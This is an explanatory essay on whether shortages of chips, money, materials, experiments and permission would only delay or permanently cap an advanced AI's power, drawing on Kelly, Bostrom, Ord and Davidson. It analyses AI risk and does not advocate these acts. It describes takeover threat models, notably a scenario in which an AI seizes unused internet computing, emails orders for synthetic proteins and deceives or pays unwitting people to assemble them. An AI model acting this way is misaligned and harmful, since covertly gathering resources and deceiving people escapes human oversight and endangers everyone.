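# Do shortages of resources and experiments only delay the power of advanced AI, or do they cap it?

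## The objection that intelligence needs resources and experiments

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which one AI system, or many working together, gains control of the world and people cannot win it back. Most accounts of how this could happen begin with superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. A common objection is that such an AI could exist but might not be able to do very much, at least at first. Critics argue that intelligence produces plans, but carrying them out requires chips, money, materials, machines, helpers and experiments, and thinking harder does not make these arrive any sooner.

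People have raised this objection since at least 2008. In *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, the physicist Shahin Kaveh (2026) complained that extinction scenarios contain tens of thousands of words on the computer science of a hostile superintelligence but only two or three vague paragraphs on the killing. Kaveh thinks the people who write them treat the physical world like a computer that a clever enough program can hack, as though a superintelligence could copy the world's supply chains overnight.

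### The overnight scenario

The objection first arose in response to a scenario based on a 1965 idea from the mathematician I. J. Good. As Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues recount in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Good proposed that machines would one day be smart enough to make themselves smarter, would then find further improvements, and would soon leave human intelligence far behind. Good called this the "intelligence explosion"; later writers called it the Singularity. In *Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge expected it to happen faster than any earlier technical revolution, because it would be a runaway growth in intelligence.

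An intelligence explosion by itself leaves the machine with a great deal of thought and nothing else. The best-known route from there to physical power runs through the post. In the 2000s the Singularity Institute, a research group that now goes by the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published a version with roughly these steps:

1. A smarter-than-human AI takes over the unused computing power on the internet, within hours.
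2. In a few more hours it solves the protein folding problem for artificial proteins. A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a shape, and the shape largely settles what the protein does, so anyone who can work out which chain gives which shape can design molecular parts.
3. It emails rush orders to a dozen firms that make such chains for paying customers.
4. Two days later the parcels arrive. The proteins, once mixed, assemble themselves into a tiny device that responds to sound and can build more advanced devices.

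Yudkowsky (2008), a co-founder of the institute, told a similar story in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* and put the turnaround at about a week. A mind running a million times faster than a human one would do more than 19,000 years of thinking in that week, so Yudkowsky said it might well find a faster method. In later retellings, the AI also pays or persuades someone who doesn't know who the client is to mix the proteins in a beaker.

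The AI in this story has no factory, laboratory or army of its own, so it hires other people's, a little at a time, without anyone noticing. The story also assumes that the design works more or less the first time. Quinn (2026), in *sensor-actuator bandwidth is an undertheorized crux about takeoff dynamics*, highlights this assumption by distinguishing a mind that invents nanotechnology (machinery built at the scale of molecules) in one shot from one that gets there eventually by trial and error. Much of the dispute depends on which kind of mind a superintelligence would be.

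Part of the scenario has held up. Critics used to ask how anyone could know that even a superintelligence would solve protein folding. AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, has since learned to predict the shapes of natural proteins, and its creators won a Nobel Prize for it. Both sides can cite AlphaFold, though, because it learned from protein shapes that laboratories had spent decades measuring.

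The people who told the story have also moved some way from it. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares still guess that inventing nanotechnology is mostly a matter of thinking, with a testing phase that need not be long. But they deliberately left nanotechnology out of the book's takeover story, and they hold that humanity would lose to a superintelligence even if such technology were impossible. Refuting the story about parcels of protein therefore doesn't rule out a takeover. A review in Lawfare, however, listed whether a hostile AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity among three questions that the book leaves open. Belief in a very fast rise remains widespread among AI researchers and entrepreneurs, as the economist Noah Smith wrote when introducing Naam (2026), *Where’s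 the “intelligence explosion”?*, a sceptic's essay on self-improving AI.

### Kelly's "Thinkism"

Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, gave the objection its name. In his essay *Thinkism* (2008), on the blog The Technium, he imagines that a smarter-than-human AI appears on the web on 12 February 2045, the 97th birthday of the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil. Kelly writes that "not much" happens the next day. He then quotes the Singularity Institute's overnight scenario as the view he opposes.

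Kelly argues that the scenario confuses intelligence with work. The institute had written that even humans could probably overcome the remaining technical difficulties if they had hundreds of years to think about them. Kelly took this to reveal an assumption that intelligence alone can solve problems, a belief Kelly calls "thinkism." In ordinary science, Kelly counters, people run experiments, build prototypes, fail, and collect data that they could not have obtained just by thinking about the existing literature.

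The argument relies mainly on two examples, the living cell and the particle collider. To cure cancer or slow ageing, researchers have to find out how cells behave over time. A cell's metabolism runs at its own pace, so a researcher who thought a thousand times faster would still wait days, months or years for the result. To find out what happens to subatomic particles, physicists must build a very large and complicated collider. Kelly writes that without one, physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new.

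These examples involve different obstacles. Researchers can already run the cell experiment, but they can't speed it up. The collider experiment needs a machine that doesn't exist yet, so waiting won't help unless somebody builds it.

Kelly anticipated the reply that a fast enough mind could simulate the cell and skip the laboratory. Kelly agrees that simulations will come, but says people will still have to check them against real cells, and those checks can go only as fast as the cells do. When Kelly reissued the essay on Substack, a reader objected that scientists already work with detailed digital copies of parts of the world, and that experimenting on a good enough copy is simply thinking. How much such copies help presumably varies by field, depending on how good they are.

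Takeover was not really Kelly's subject. The essay is aimed at a hope, that superhuman AI would arrive in time to make people like Kurzweil immortal, and it ends by telling readers that they can relax. Carrying the argument over to hostile AI takes some care, because a treatment that must keep a patient alive for decades needs far more testing than a weapon does. Kelly also grants a good deal: that a smarter-than-human machine is probably possible, and that it would speed science up. (Some years later Kelly withdrew the first concession. In an essay that the Long Now Foundation, which Kelly co-founded, presented under the title *The AI Cargo Cult*, superhuman AI itself is a myth. That is a separate objection.)

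People who build AI accept much of this objection. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, also gives cells and particle accelerators as examples. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he rejects the idea that a superior intelligence would transform the world in seconds or days, because building hardware and running biological experiments take time. He equally rejects the idea that better-than-human intelligence would add very little. On this view, the useful question is how much being smarter helps with a given task, and over what period.

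### Intelligence and power

The objection depends on a distinction between intelligence and power. Intelligence here means the ability to solve problems, and power means the ability to bring about outcomes in the world against resistance. A chess champion in a prison cell has plenty of intelligence but hardly any power.

The standard argument for expecting intelligence to lead to power comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Superintelligence*, he observes that other animals have stronger muscles and sharper claws, but humans have cleverer brains, so the fate of the gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas. If a machine surpassed human brains, humanity's fate might similarly depend more on the machine than on humans.

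The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor interpret the same history differently in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that what matters about AI is power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment, and that humans owe their power to technology. Modern people differ little in biology from their distant ancestors, but they can alter the planet's climate because they have more knowledge and better tools.

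Both readings seem partly right. Gorillas with human tools would not have built a civilisation, so human brains were necessary. But people with brains much like ours were hunter-gatherers for most of our species' history, so brains were far from sufficient, at least for building one quickly. Bostrom's comparison is therefore decent evidence that a large advantage in intelligence can end in dominance, but poor evidence about how long that takes. It is unclear whether a superintelligence would face a similarly long wait, since it would start with all the knowledge and tools that people have already made, provided it could get access to them.

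The usual view is that a takeover would require what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a level of technological and other advantages that would let an AI achieve complete world domination. The AI would need a large enough lead to impose its will on all its rivals together, so the power it needs depends on how powerful they are. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry notes that a technology which could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not suffice today. Any bottleneck that holds back an AI therefore has to be compared with whatever holds back its opponents, who may have AI of their own.

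They also note that domination may be much harder than destruction. To dominate, an AI might also have to be safe from every later attack. An AI that wrecked civilisation and was itself destroyed in the attempt would have gained no decisive advantage. A shortage of resources or experiments that prevents lasting rule over the world may therefore still allow a catastrophe.

### What an AI could run short of

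A bottleneck is an input or step that holds back the whole process however plentiful the other inputs are. Amodei's example is an air force that has run out of planes, where hiring more pilots does little good. In the takeover debate, intelligence is the plentiful input, and five other things are treated as bottlenecks.

Computing power is the resource most relevant to an AI, which runs on chips and needs more of them to improve itself. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* sets out the sceptic's case that machine learning is empirical, and nobody can tell by reasoning alone which ideas will work. A laboratory might have a thousand ideas for training a better model but only enough chips to test ten. Smarter researchers would pick a better ten, but the other 990 would still go untested.

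An advanced AI would also need money and materials. Firms that make proteins to order charge for their work, and building a factory takes steel and copper as well as money. Kaveh puts the most weight on this part of the objection, arguing that moving enough material around the world to build a civilisation of machines would take a long time and would be even harder to do unseen.

Production requires machines and labour as well as raw materials. The design of a new chip is a computer file, but making the chip takes a factory full of specialised equipment and people or robots to run it. An AI without a body has to control equipment through a computer or instruct people to do the work.

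Experiments cause delays that more money may not remove. Quinn compares programming with ordering proteins. A programmer's tools return detailed error messages within milliseconds, while someone who orders a protein from a synthesis firm waits far longer for any feedback. A mind that learns from its mistakes therefore learns much faster in software than in chemistry.

The last is permission from other people. A drug may work and still need a regulator's approval before doctors can prescribe it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this to slow AI in general, since societies probably will not, and in their view should not, let anyone rapidly scale up experiments on people and organisations. Amodei remarks that an AI with good aims would not want to break laws or harm people. A hostile AI attempting a takeover might ignore the regulator entirely, but it would still have to pay, persuade or deceive the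 clerk who ships the order and the technician who opens the parcel.

In practice the five are linked. A collider, for example, needs money, materials, labour and the consent of several governments before it can yield an experiment. Some of the five can also substitute for others, as when money buys chips or hires workers.

### "How late?" and "how much?"

Someone who points to a bottleneck may be claiming that the AI would become as powerful as the scenario says, only later, or that its power would never get past some level. Kaveh's title allows for both claims, since it includes "by 2030" and "probably ever". Evidence of a delay need not be evidence of a cap. If a necessary experiment takes a year, nobody will have its result this month, but that doesn't show what the AI can do in the year after.

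If shortages only delay the power of advanced AI, the danger remains but society gains time. The value of that time depends on how long it lasts and how people use it. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) ask what would follow if a century of technological progress happened in a decade, and worry that existing institutions, built for slower change, would not keep up. Five extra years could help those institutions a lot if people spent them preparing, but would help very little if everyone followed Kelly's advice to relax.

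If shortages of resources and experiments keep advanced AI from gaining much power, many precautions against takeover are wasteful and some are harmful. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that drastic interventions designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would do real harm if AI turns out to be a technology like others. They prefer general resilience, meaning a society that can absorb many kinds of shocks. Alternatively, how much power AI can gain may depend on something that people can withhold. If new weapons take many rounds of laboratory work, for example, it makes sense to keep untrusted AI out of laboratories and to watch for suspicious orders of materials. Those measures would be close to useless if the first delivery were enough to make the weapon.

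Governments have to make decisions about advanced AI before anyone knows whether shortages of resources and experiments will cap its power or only delay it. According to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 473*, the research organisation RAND has advised the United States to spend money now on keeping its options open, because so much about the path to superintelligence is uncertain. RAND's recommendations range from tools for assessing what domestic and foreign AI systems can do to "break-glass" plans for a crisis, which are useful only if the government has time to carry them out.

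## Delay, speed limit and cap defined

The difference between a delay and a cap is easiest to see on a graph of an AI's power over time. Power has no agreed unit, so the units here are imaginary. Suppose an AI with everything it needs would gain 10 units a year, reaching 50 after 5 years and 200 after 20. A bottleneck can change this line in several ways.

A shortage can make the AI start late. If an AI that gains 10 units a year can do nothing for the first five years because a chip factory is unfinished, it has 50 units after 10 years and 200 after 25. It still reaches every level, but five years late. A delay is extra time before the AI reaches a level that remains reachable. A slower climb also causes delay, which grows with the level. At 5 units a year instead of 10, the AI reaches 50 units five years late and 200 units twenty years late.

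A speed limit is an upper bound on how fast power can grow. By itself it sets no final level. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces one such limit to the generation time, the time one round of self-improvement takes. Ord thinks it very unlikely that anyone can bring this time arbitrarily close to zero. Suppose each round takes six months, the minimum possible. If each round adds 5 units, power grows steadily by 10 units a year. If each round doubles power instead, an AI that starts with 10 units has 80 after eighteen months and 320 after two and a half years. Power does not level off in either case. But the minimum does rule out the most extreme kind of intelligence explosion, in which power passes every finite level by a certain date, because infinitely many rounds would have to fit into a finite time. Slower growth could still be very dangerous.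 Ord points out that AI research at only ten times its human pace would fit a decade of progress into each year.

Growth can also keep slowing without ever stopping, because each gain makes the next one harder. If the yearly gain is inversely proportional to the power already reached, power grows like the square root of time, so reaching twice the power takes four times as long. If the gains shrink exponentially as power rises, power grows like the logarithm of time, which is far slower. Ord tabulates both curves, and neither has a ceiling. So if ideas are getting harder to find, that is a reason to expect slower growth, but not by itself a reason to expect growth to stop. Ord also notes that the growth models economists usually apply to AI describe diminishing returns with a formula that can never bring growth to a halt. Those models have no cap because of the formula chosen, so they are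 poor evidence that no cap exists.

A cap is a level that power never passes, however long the process runs. Ord's simplest example starts from exponential growth and subtracts a braking term:

rate of growth = kA − kA²/K

Here A is the AI's capability, k is its early growth rate and K is the cap. When A is a hundredth of K, the cap reduces growth by 1%, too little to notice. When A is half of K, growth is halved, and when A reaches K, growth stops. The same process can reach a speed limit first and a cap later. Ord finds it plausible that progress would accelerate while AI takes over the research, settle at a fast but constant percentage rate once the rounds can't get any shorter, and only then level off.

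Many of the caps in this debate are conditional caps, which hold only while some input is missing. For example, an AI that has worked out how to make a better chip but has no access to a chip factory is limited to what existing chips can do. However long it waits, that cap will remain unless it gets access to a factory.

Speed limits can also be conditional. The economist Phil Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds. Today's tools limit how much research effort the factory can use at once. An accurate simulator of the production line would raise that limit, since engineers could test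 many changes side by side. Depending on how quickly such tools improve, Trammell expects automated research to cause an explosion of progress on the usual schedule, a slower explosion, or a higher growth rate that does not keep rising, with progress continuing in all three cases.

### The missing collider

Kelly's remark that physicists would learn nothing new without a collider describes a conditional cap, so how much it proves depends on whether they can get one.

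Physicists have built several particle colliders, but slowly. The largest is the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. According to CERN's *FCC Study media kit*, physicists made the case for it in 1984, waited some ten years for approval, and needed 25 years to develop and install the magnets. It started up in 2009. Three years later physicists used it to find the Higgs boson, a particle that theorists had predicted in the 1960s but nobody could confirm until the machine existed.

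CERN wants to build a successor, the Future Circular Collider, in a ring-shaped tunnel 91 kilometres long. Physics Today's *If CERN can come up with the requisite billions* (2026) reports that a feasibility study found no technical barriers, which leaves money and time as the obstacles. The project would cost 15.3 billion Swiss francs (about $19 billion), slightly more than a third of it for excavation. CERN has until the end of 2028 to find the funds and decide, and the first data could arrive around 2045.

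Governments can also refuse to continue a project, as the US Congress did in 1993 when it cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider in Texas after construction had begun. The collider would have reached about three times the energy of CERN's present machine, and more than thirty years later physicists still cannot study collisions at those energies. The physicist Florencia Canelli (2026), in *Europe wants to build the biggest particle accelerator on Earth*, recalls that CERN's project survived similar resistance, but the laboratory lost roughly 800 permanent jobs. She attributes the different outcomes to the willingness to see the project through and thinks physics had little to do with them.

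A collider can therefore be built, but building it is slow and requires other people's consent. Kelly's example supports a delay of decades. It would support a permanent cap only if physicists could never get the machine. A much smarter physicist might shorten the wait by designing a cheaper collider or arguing better for the money, but people would still have to dig the tunnel.

The "nothing new" in Kelly's remark is also too strong. In *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics*, Moreno, Bright-Thonney and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents a short instruction, some archived collider data and access to earlier papers. The agents planned the analysis, selected the relevant collisions, estimated the errors and drafted the paper, while other agents reviewed each stage. Humans stepped in at a single checkpoint. Some of the data came from the Large Electron-Positron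 collider, which CERN shut down in 2000. The agents used these records to measure something nobody had measured before in such data, the pattern in which particles split and shed energy as they fly out of a collision. Further analysis of a closed machine's data can therefore produce new knowledge, but it cannot show what happens at energies the machine never reached.

A long wait for a discovery does not prove that people lacked equipment, because sometimes the missing input is an idea. *Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, points out that people had lenses at least 2,700 years ago but did not discover cells through a microscope until 1665. The example is only suggestive, since ancient glass may have been too poor for microscopes.

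A gap in an AI's knowledge matters to the question of AI takeover only if the AI needs that knowledge to gain power. Never learning what happens at very high energies would not weaken an AI unless its plans depended on that physics, but lacking a chip factory could matter much more.

### The shopping trip and Amdahl's law

In Kelly's other example, the living cell, the only problem is the wait. *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, compares this kind of bottleneck to a three-hour grocery trip. Two hours go on riding a horse to the store and back, and one goes on picking out the food. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes and the whole trip to 72. A vehicle a hundred times faster would cut the trip to about 61 minutes, but no vehicle can get it below one hour.

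This is an instance of Amdahl's law, which carries the name of the computer architect Gene Amdahl. Amdahl presented the argument in 1967, to show how little a computer gains when only part of its work speeds up. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies the law to scientific progress:

speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f/S)

Here f is the share of the original time taken by the part that speeds up, and S is how many times faster that part becomes. On the shopping trip f is two thirds and S is 10, so the whole trip becomes 2.5 times as fast. As S grows without limit, the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − f), which is 3 for this trip. Duraisamy argues that in science even very powerful AI mainly addresses some of the bottlenecks, and lists others such as collecting samples from the ocean floor, paying for telescopes and factories, and certifying that aircraft are safe. If thinking takes up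 40% of the time in a research project, even instant thought makes the project only 1.67 times as fast.

That severely limits the speed-up, but the shopping still gets done. A ten-year project that is 40% thinking still takes six years if the thinking takes no time. Amdahl's law adds up steps that each come to an end, so the total time is always finite. To show a cap, someone has to show that one of the steps cannot happen at all. If the store has closed for good, the shopper will not get any food there, however fast the trip. Kelly's cell experiment is like the hour in the aisles, while the collider is like a store that hasn't opened yet.

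The law also treats the length of the slow part as fixed, but people often manage to shorten it. If Anyone Builds It concedes that brilliant reasoners must sometimes wait for results, but expects them to work on shortening the wait. Its example is the Human Genome Project, which planners expected to take fifteen years and $3 billion. The project finished two years early and $300 million under budget, with most of the mapping done in the last two years by better methods. Two years out of fifteen is a modest saving, but the late burst suggests that a project's early pace is a poor guide to its pace at the end.

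The law also does not limit how much work can be done at the same time. Ten shoppers with ten cars bring home ten times as much food in the same 1.2 hours. An AI that has to wait a month for each experiment could run thousands at once if it had the laboratories. Running experiments in parallel helps when they are independent, but much less when each one depends on the result of the last.

### Three curves and two thresholds

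A process with a cap is not necessarily less dangerous than one without, as three invented curves show. In each formula, t is the time in years.

| | Steady: 10t | Slowing: 10√t | Capped: 100(1 − e^(−t/10)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power after 1 year | 10 | 10 | 9.5 |
| Power after 5 years | 50 | 22 | 39 |
| Power after 20 years | 200 | 45 | 86 |
| Power after 100 years | 1,000 | 100 | just under 100 |
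| Time to reach 50 units | 5 years | 25 years | 6.9 years |
| Time to reach 200 units | 20 years | 400 years | never |

The steady curve has a speed limit of 10 units a year and no cap. The slowing curve has no cap either, but each step takes longer than the last. The capped curve starts as fast as the steady one and then levels off just below 100.

A cap prevents a takeover only if it is below the level that the AI needs. Suppose that an AI needs 50 units to take over. The capped process reaches that level in 6.9 years, almost two years after the steady one and about eighteen years before the slowing one, so its cap doesn't prevent the takeover. If the AI needs 200 units instead, the capped process never reaches that level, and the slowing one takes 400 years.

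A high cap may make little difference. Suppose a fourth process starts at the same 10 units a year but levels off at 1,000 units instead of 100. It reaches 200 units after 22.3 years, compared with 20 for the steady curve, so for that threshold the cap amounts to a delay of a little over two years. Showing that AI's power has a limit, as it surely does in a finite universe, therefore establishes very little unless the critic also says roughly where the limit is. That limit has to be compared with the power needed to wreck civilisation or to rule it. These are different levels, and both change as the AI's opponents get stronger or weaker.

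The choice of unit can change the shape of an AI's progress curve, but not when the AI passes a given threshold. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose progress looks like a straight line in the usual chess ratings and like an exponential in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. A change of unit can even create or remove a ceiling. For example, the average time a system runs between mistakes can grow without limit, while its percentage of correct answers cannot exceed 100. But if an AI becomes able in year seven to defeat everyone who resists it, the date is the same on any scale. So it is more useful to ask when an AI would pass a threshold than whether its curve looks flat.

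### What early data can settle

After one year, the steady and capped curves stand at 10 and 9.5 units. After two years they stand at 20 and about 18, and the capped curve is already nearly a fifth of the way to its cap. Someone whose measurements are off by 10% could not tell the two apart until the third year, even though the steady curve grows forever. If the cap were 1,000 units, the same observer would need more than twenty years to tell them apart.

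Researchers have also fitted both exponential and S-shaped curves to measurements of real AI systems. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task (in working time for a human expert) that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR fitted an exponential curve to the leading models since 2019 and found that the horizon doubled about every seven months. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits an S-shaped curve to the same kind of data, from 15 models up to November 2025. This curve passes its inflection point, after which growth slows, on 6 June 2025. The paper also multiplies two S-curves, one for a system's basic abilities and one for its reasoning. The resulting forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens.

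Ge and colleagues write that data alone cannot rule out either pattern, and they do not claim to have shown that a plateau is coming. They also warn that comparing the size of the errors is not a fair test, because the curves were fitted by different methods and judged on the data used to fit them. Other people saw the arrival of reasoning models, which train to work through a problem before answering, as a reason to expect faster growth. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds a clear acceleration in several measures from 2024, around the time those models came out, though perhaps mainly in fields like programming and mathematics where computers can check the answers. A new technology that is still taking off can look much the same for a while as one that is halfway to its ceiling.

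Later data count against the early plateau. An S-curve of this kind is at half its final height at its inflection point, so the simple fit implied that time horizons would never exceed about double their June 2025 level. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By early 2026, METR's published estimates for leading models had reached many hours, which makes a ceiling of two or three hours unlikely. These estimates cannot show whether there is a much higher ceiling, and Ord notes that METR's tasks only go up to 16 hours of human work, so the test cannot measure horizons beyond that. The time horizon also measures problem-solving rather than power, and power might reach its limits earlier or later.

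More generally, Ord concludes from the mathematics that without strong assumptions about the form of the curve, measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, because that depends on the whole curve. The same goes for a cap. Better evidence for a cap would be knowledge of the mechanism, such as which input runs out, at what level, and whether anyone could replace it.

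### Delays long enough to work like caps

Some delays are so long that in practice they are no different from a cap. A quantity that equals 10 times the natural logarithm of (1 + t) after t years also starts out growing at 10 units a year, and it never stops growing. It reaches 50 units after about 147 years and 200 units after about 485 million years. A government that is planning for the next fifty years can plan as if it will never reach either level.

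How long a delay must last to count as "never" depends on who is waiting. Physicists who hoped to use the cancelled Texas collider have already waited most of a career. The Future Circular Collider would start in the mid-2040s and collide electrons and positrons for about fifteen years. The proton machine that could exceed the energies planned for Texas would come after that, so probably not before about 2060. The experiments are physically possible, but many of the people who were planning them in 1993 will not live to see the results.

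Even a long delay differs from a cap, because speeding up the process shortens the delay but leaves the cap in place. If the slowing curve ran a hundred times faster, it would reach 200 units in 4 years instead of 400. At the same speed-up, the capped curve would reach 50 units in under a month but would still never reach 200. The logarithmic curve would still need almost five million years, so no speed-up that anyone is likely to achieve would make that delay short. The 400-year delay would last only if nobody, including the AI, found a much faster way to do the work.

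## When computing power for research is fixed

Economists and AI researchers have modelled the limit on computing power for research in more detail than any other bottleneck. If an AI company trained a system able to do all the work of its human researchers, it could run many thousands of copies on the chips it already owns. The copies could work on improving algorithms, the methods that determine how much ability a given amount of computing produces. With better algorithms, each copy would need less computing power, so the company could run more copies on the same chips, and these would find further improvements. If progress kept accelerating in this way without any new chips, the result would be a software intelligence explosion.

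Having copies of an AI do AI research on existing chips might be the quickest route to superintelligence, because nobody has to build a factory or wait for a delivery. But the copies need chips to run experiments as well as to think. If a company had a million of these researchers and no more chips than before, most of them might have to wait to run their experiments.

### The constant-elasticity formula

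Tom Davidson, a researcher at the organisation Forethought, puts the problem in economists' terms in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*. Economists have a standard formula for predicting output from labour and capital. Davidson applies it to AI research:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace at which AI software improves, K is the computing power available for research, and L is the amount of research labour, human and artificial. All three equal 1 today. The weight α, between 0 and 1, is how much computing matters relative to labour, and ρ (rho) measures how well one input can replace the other. Economists often quote the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), instead. If ρ is zero, σ is 1, and extra labour can raise the pace without limit even when computing power is fixed. If ρ is negative, σ is below 1, and fixed computing power caps the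 pace however much labour is added.

If K stays at 1 while L grows, L^ρ shrinks towards zero because ρ is negative. The labour term drops out, leaving a ceiling of α^(1/ρ). With equal weights (α = 0.5), that is 2^(1/|ρ|), where |ρ| is ρ without its minus sign. The table shows how many times faster than today software would improve.

| ρ | σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited labour |
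|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 316 | no ceiling |

Small differences in ρ hardly matter in the first column but have a very large effect in the last. With ten times the labour, the pace rises by a factor of 1.8 to 3.2, depending on the row, so a company at that stage could easily misjudge which row it is in.

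The ceilings also depend on the equal weights Davidson assumes throughout. For a company that spends efficiently, α is the share of the research budget initially spent on computing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers' salaries were about a third of the cost of training AI models. If computing made up the rest, α would be two thirds, and the ceiling at ρ = −0.2 would drop from 32 to about 8.

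### What a speed limit does to the level

Because Y is a pace, each of these ceilings is a speed limit. A company at the 32-fold ceiling improves its software much faster than today, and nothing in the formula makes the improvement stop. Finding out how good the software eventually gets takes a second equation, which Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, takes from the economics of growth:

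dA/dt = δR^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of the software and dA/dt is its improvement per year. R is research effort, and δ is a constant that sets the units. The exponent λ, at most 1, allows for researchers who duplicate each other's work. If λ is 0.5, four times the effort only doubles the progress. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β were zero, constant effort would produce constant percentage growth. The larger β is, the more growth slows as the software improves.

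Now suppose that research effort has hit its ceiling, so that δR^λ is a constant, c. Dividing both sides by A^(1−β) and adding up the progress over t years gives

A^β = A₀^β + βct

where A₀ is the level at the start. A^β grows by the same amount every year, for ever, so A eventually passes any level anyone cares to name. Its growth rate, however, is c/A^β, which falls as A rises. The shortage of computing power has therefore produced no cap, only growth that keeps slowing.

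How much it slows depends on β. Take software that improves at a continuous rate of 100% a year at today's effort, and let AI researchers raise the pace 32-fold overnight. With A₀ = 1, the equation gives these results for two values of β:

| | β = 0.5 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Level after t years | (1 + 16t)² | 1 + 32t |
| Level after 1 year | 289 | 33 |
| Time to a thousandfold gain | 1.9 years | 31 years |
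| Time to a millionfold gain | 62 years | about 31,000 years |
| Growth is back to 100% a year | after 1.9 years | after 1 year |

In both columns, a burst of very fast progress is followed by a long slowdown. Growth falls back to its rate before automation once the software is 1,024 times better in one case and 32 times better in the other. In general, a speed-up by a factor of M carries the software to M^(1/β) times its starting level before growth returns to its original rate, so with a lower speed limit the burst also ends at a lower software level. Still, without any speed-up, the thousandfold gain would take 61 years or 999 years at constant effort, so a company at the speed limit gets there far sooner.

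Tadepalli estimates that when cumulative research effort doubles, the efficiency of AI software doubles about 1.07 times, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. If researchers never duplicate each other's work, β is about 0.9, with a range of about 0.4 to 2.2. The slower column is closer to this central estimate, though the faster one is well within the range. If researchers do duplicate work, β is lower, but a given increase in effort also speeds up progress less.

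Like the growth models that Ord discusses, the formula itself rules out a cap on A, so it cannot show whether something other than scarce computing power imposes one.

### Epoch AI's argument and Davidson's replies

The best-known version of the economic objection comes from the research group Epoch AI, in a post that Davidson quotes at length. Epoch argued that if insight and experiments are complements, a software-driven acceleration can last only until computing power runs short. Nobody had a good estimate of how strongly the two complement each other in AI research, so Epoch turned to other industries. One study had put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing at 0.7 (ρ = −0.4). Epoch thought even this value was enough to end any software explosion before software became ten times more efficient.

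Davidson was unsure how Epoch derived that last figure from the elasticity. One possible derivation uses the growth equation. At ρ = −0.4, the pace can rise at most 5.7-fold, and with β = 1, growth returns to its original rate once the software is 5.7 times better. With β = 0.5, this would happen at about a 32-fold improvement (5.7 squared), which is more than Epoch allowed but still far from an explosion.

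Davidson gives several reasons to doubt that estimates from manufacturing apply to AI research. The studies mostly measure effects within a year or so, while estimates over longer periods put ρ closer to zero, perhaps because firms need time to reorganise around a new mix of inputs. Fast-thinking AI researchers might reorganise in days or weeks. The studies also cover roughly twofold changes in the ratio of labour to capital, whereas an explosion would change it by many factors of ten. And they consider the effect of adding workers but not of making them smarter. In a survey that Davidson cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best. Their median answer was six times. If they are right, talented humans alone would exceed Epoch's ceiling of 5.7, but eight guesses are weak evidence.

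Another reply is that computing power matters only because it allows experiments, and with better algorithms, experiments need less of it. When a company's algorithms become twice as efficient, it can run twice as many experiments of a given kind on the same chips, so the supposedly fixed input grows along with the software. In the growth equation, research effort R would rise in proportion to A, making the right-hand side a multiple of A^(1+λ−β). The ceiling disappears, and progress accelerates if λ is larger than β. Tadepalli estimates the ratio λ/β at 1.07, barely above the threshold of 1. This is probably Davidson's best argument, but by itself it shows that an explosion is possible and gives little reason to think one is likely.

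A sceptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs matter. Better algorithms don't allow more of these experiments, because the largest runs use the better algorithms too. Davidson replies that researchers may be able to extrapolate from small experiments. He adds that the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years, because training runs grew faster than the total supply of chips, yet progress in algorithms did not slow down. This is a real problem for the view that such experiments are indispensable, but less so for a milder version of that view, because the number of researchers grew quickly over the same decade and may have compensated for the drop in experiments.

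Davidson also thinks the ceilings are implausibly low. Trillions of superintelligent researchers could design better experiments, stop failing ones early and tune every part of the system, so he considers a maximum speed-up below 10-fold implausible and one below 30-fold somewhat implausible. He therefore puts ρ between −0.2 and 0. He bases these estimates on his own judgement and on conversations with AI researchers, and other people with experience of such research disagree.

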